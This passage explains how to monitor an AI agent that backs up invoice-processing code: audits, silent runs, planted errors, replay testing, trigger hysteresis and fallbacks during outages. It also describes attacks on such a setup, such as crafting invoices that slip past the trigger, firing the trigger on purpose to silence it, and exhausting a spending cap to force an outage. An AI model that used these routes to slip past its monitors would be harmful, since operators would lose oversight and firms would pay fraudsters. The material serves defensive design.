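*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows how much the guarantee can weaken. Suppose the code is guaranteed to keep and mishandle at most 0.5% of all invoices. If 2% of invoices change into a new kind, that limit rises to 2.5%. In the earlier example, the suppliers' change in tax practice affected exactly 2% of invoices, and the bad payments that the code kept rose from 0.2% to 2.1% of the total.

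The guarantee concerns the average invoice, but a fraudster deliberately sends only invoices that the code gets wrong and the trigger misses. With 100 of these a day, the error rate among invoices left with the code would rise from 0.21% to 1.27%, and for the fraudster's own invoices it would be 100%. Rahman and colleagues tested their method against attackers who tried several texts and used the one that was hardest to detect. The method usually stayed within its limits, but they claim a guarantee only if new cases resemble the old ones or the operator recalibrates.

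Even the order in which cases arrive can affect whether a threshold keeps errors within its limit. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) ran a standard conformal method ten times on school mathematics questions in an adversarial order. The standard method exceeded its 5% error limit every time, but only slightly, at 5.4%. With another order, the error rate reached 14.6%. The paper's own method, designed to stay within the limit at every point in the stream, did so in all ten runs of every test.

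Kotte proves that no method can answer cases and guarantee protection against any possible shift if it learns outcomes only for the cases it answers. The method also needs outcomes for the cases it declines. A monitor with both kinds of feedback broke no limits in the 16 transfers where the other methods had failed, because it declined whenever it couldn't certify its answers.

Kotte's system of adaptive thresholds at least received the outcome of every case it answered. The invoice firm doesn't learn the outcome of every invoice, so it has to look for errors among the ones it left with the code.

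### Random audits

The log doesn't show how many errors the trigger misses. It would contain the same 670 escalations, about 180 of them warranted, whether the firm's code made 200 errors a day and the trigger missed 20, or the code made 2,000 and the trigger missed 1,820. The missed errors in the second case would cost $91,000 a day.

A random audit of the 9,330 invoices that stay with the code distinguishes the two firms. If a clerk checks 1% of them, about 93 a day, the first firm finds about one error every five days, because 20 of the 9,330 are wrong. The second finds about 18 a day.

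Finding no errors is informative only after many checks. If the true error rate were 0.5%, the chance of checking n invoices without finding an error would be 0.995 to the power n, which falls below 5% at n = 598. After about 600 clean checks, or six to seven days, the firm can be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.5%. For a limit of 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 clean checks. Dividing three by the limit gives the approximate number of checks needed.

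A firm with a true error rate of 0.21% has only a 28% chance of getting through 600 checks without an error. It can instead plan a larger audit of 2,100 checks, in which up to five errors still support the 0.5% limit. That audit would take a little over three weeks, and this firm would pass it about 70% of the time. The firm has to fix the number of checks in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps extending the audit until the result looks good.

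The audit reveals a large deterioration much faster. After the change in tax practice, 210 of the unescalated invoices are wrong, so the clerk finds about two errors a day instead of one every five days.

The firm may sample some groups more heavily, such as invoices just below a known limit, but then it has to weight the results to estimate the total number of errors correctly. If it checks 20% of those invoices and 1% of the others, each error found counts as five in the first group and 100 in the second.

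### Silent runs, planted errors and replay

An audit shows how often the code is wrong, but not whether the agent would have done better. The firm can test this with a silent run, in which the agent processes an invoice that the code has kept and the firm records its answer without acting on it. A clerk still has to settle disagreements, because in the example the code would be at fault in only about one in 25 of them.

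The agent must not be able to change records during a silent run, or the test could cause the firm to pay a fraudster. Before letting a new trigger call the agent, the firm can also run the trigger silently and log which invoices it would have escalated.

Planting errors tests the trigger much faster than waiting for real ones. The firm alters copies of genuine invoices, for example by changing a bank account, and counts how many set off the trigger. If 59 planted errors of one kind all set it off, the firm can be 95% sure that the trigger catches at least 95% of errors of that kind. The code must treat the altered invoices like any others until payment, which must be blocked.

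This result covers only errors that somebody thought to plant. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, warns against tests whose cases or right answers come from the developer or model under test. It recommends fixing the cases and the pass mark before the first run. Planted errors are useful because their right answers are known by construction. They can also expose what the catalogue calls a decorative check, which the program computes and records although no decision depends on it.

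Replay means rerunning old cases with known outcomes after each change to the code, model or prompt. The firm should compare the results case by case, because a change that corrects the results for ten invoices and introduces errors in ten others leaves the average the same. Handschuh and colleagues' system stores every model answer with its date and inputs, so a developer who changes only the rules can repeat a run without calling the model. Testing a new model requires new runs, preferably several per case, because an agent's answers vary between runs.

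A new model probably needs a new threshold too. When Shen corrected the stated confidence of all the models with one setting, the average calibration error was 0.157. Using a separate setting for each question set barely changed the error (0.155), but using one for each combination of model and question set reduced it to 0.072.

Old cases can't reveal kinds of error that haven't appeared yet. Also, if developers adjust the threshold after every replay until it handles the old cases correctly, the result no longer predicts performance on new ones. The firm can delay this by keeping some cases back for the final check and adding newly audited invoices.

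### Triggers that fire again and again

Some triggers depend on a running quantity instead of single cases. Suppose the firm calls an agent to investigate when more than 10% of the past hour's invoices have failed the order lookup. If the share hovers between 9.9% and 10.1%, the trigger could fire every few minutes for the same fault.

Separate on and off thresholds prevent this. The trigger fires at 10% and can't fire again until the share has fallen to 4%. Wang proves that, in the simplest case, the time between reaching the lower threshold and the next firing is at least the gap between the thresholds divided by the largest possible change per step. If the share can move by at most one point a minute, the minimum is six minutes.

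In Wang's engine data, the shortest intervals were 1.6 to 2.2 times this minimum. But the guarantee depends on the largest change, and one change in a hundred was at least 17 times the average, so a sudden jump can make the trigger fire again almost at once.

A minimum interval between calls limits how often the agent runs, however the signal behaves, but it delays the response to a new fault. Suppose the interval is 30 minutes and a second fault, which spoils 10% of invoices, begins just after a call. If invoices arrive evenly around the clock, the code mishandles about 21 before the agent can start, which costs about $1,000, while the interval saves one $0.50 run.

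Separate thresholds can delay the trigger longer. If the agent fails to repair the first fault, the share never falls to 4% and the trigger stays off indefinitely. The firm can add a time limit after which the trigger may fire again, or pass the case to a person. An outsider may also set off the trigger deliberately and send a false invoice while it is off. A separate interval for each kind of fault makes this attack harder.

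For triggers that check single invoices, a pause would leave bad invoices with the code. Grouping cases with the same cause is a better remedy for repeated calls. If a supplier changes its format and 1,000 invoices fail, the firm can hold them, let the agent examine a few and then correct the code.

*From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) automates something similar for language models. When the large model solves a question, it also writes advice that the small model later receives for similar questions. This reduced calls to the large model by up to 48%. But the small model's behaviour changes as the advice accumulates, so a threshold certified beforehand should be tested again.

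### When the agent fails or is unavailable

An escalated case needs a default for when no usable answer comes back. If the agent is down for a day and the code settles the 670 escalated invoices, the firm's costs rise from $3,010 to $10,000. If the firm holds those invoices until the next day, it avoids the extra errors but pays late. Holding is cheaper if a day's delay costs less than about $10 per invoice. At SF Express, where the code's default approval was more accurate than the model, letting the default stand during an outage would make more sense.

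The program also has to recognise when the agent has failed. Handschuh and colleagues insist on separate records for a failed call, an unreadable reply, an unclear judgement and a fact that the rules can't establish. Of the hackathon systems they reviewed, one recorded an unreachable model as "yes" and another recorded an unreadable reply as "clean", so both treated a failure as an approval.

Their catalogue describes two ways to combine code and a model when wrongly approving a case is much worse than wrongly holding it. Both rank the possible verdicts by strictness, for example as release, hold and block, and adopt the stricter of the code's and the model's verdicts, as the guard in *AgentTrust* did.

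- In a **strict union**, a failed or unreadable model call counts as "hold".
- With a **rule floor**, a failed call leaves the code's verdict in place.

One hackathon entry tested the strict union on 500 synthetic invoices, using Apertus, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

| | Wrongly paid, of 300 that should not be paid | Legitimate invoices held, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 178 | 2 |
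| Code alone | 89 | not reported |
| Strict union | 0 | 7 |

The model and the code must have failed on different invoices, because if their errors had been unrelated, both would have passed about 53 of the 300. In a separate blind test, run before the team added some of its checks, the model alone paid 337 of 600 bad invoices, the code alone paid 174, and the union paid 29, or about 5%. That 5% is probably a better guide to unfamiliar fraud than the perfect result. Handschuh and colleagues took all these figures from the team's files and didn't rerun the tests.

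The union held 3.5% of legitimate invoices, compared with 1% for the model alone. At that rate, the example firm would hold about 343 of its 9,800 legitimate invoices each day. Checking them at five minutes each would take a clerk almost 29 hours. Because the test included only 200 legitimate invoices, the true share could be from about 1.4% to 7%. The union also calls the model on every invoice, so it loses the savings a trigger would provide.

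During a model outage, a strict union holds every invoice, while a rule floor pays any invoice the code alone would pay, which in this test included 89 of the 300 bad ones. Handschuh and colleagues recommend the rule floor when holding everything would cost more than the errors the code misses, and they advise recording that the model was unavailable. A firm with a trigger can take a middle course and hold only the escalated invoices.

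Outsiders may be able to cause the outage, for example by sending enough requests to use up a spending cap. A fraudster who does this under a rule floor then only has to get past the code, while under a strict union the outage stops the firm from paying anyone.

An agent can also answer on time and be wrong. Wang found 20 diagnoses out of 1,600 in which a language model rated an engine problem as low or medium in severity despite a strongly abnormal signal. Wang suggests that the system escalate such contradictions automatically, ask the model again if its diagnosis cites fewer than two sensor readings, and send poorly supported diagnoses to a person.

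The agent may also fail halfway through its work. If it crashes after paying an invoice but before reporting the payment, a simple retry could pay twice. In Handschuh and colleagues' system, each external request has its own identity and runs at most once. A second attempt counts as a new request, so the invoice firm would also need to check whether the first payment went out before allowing another.
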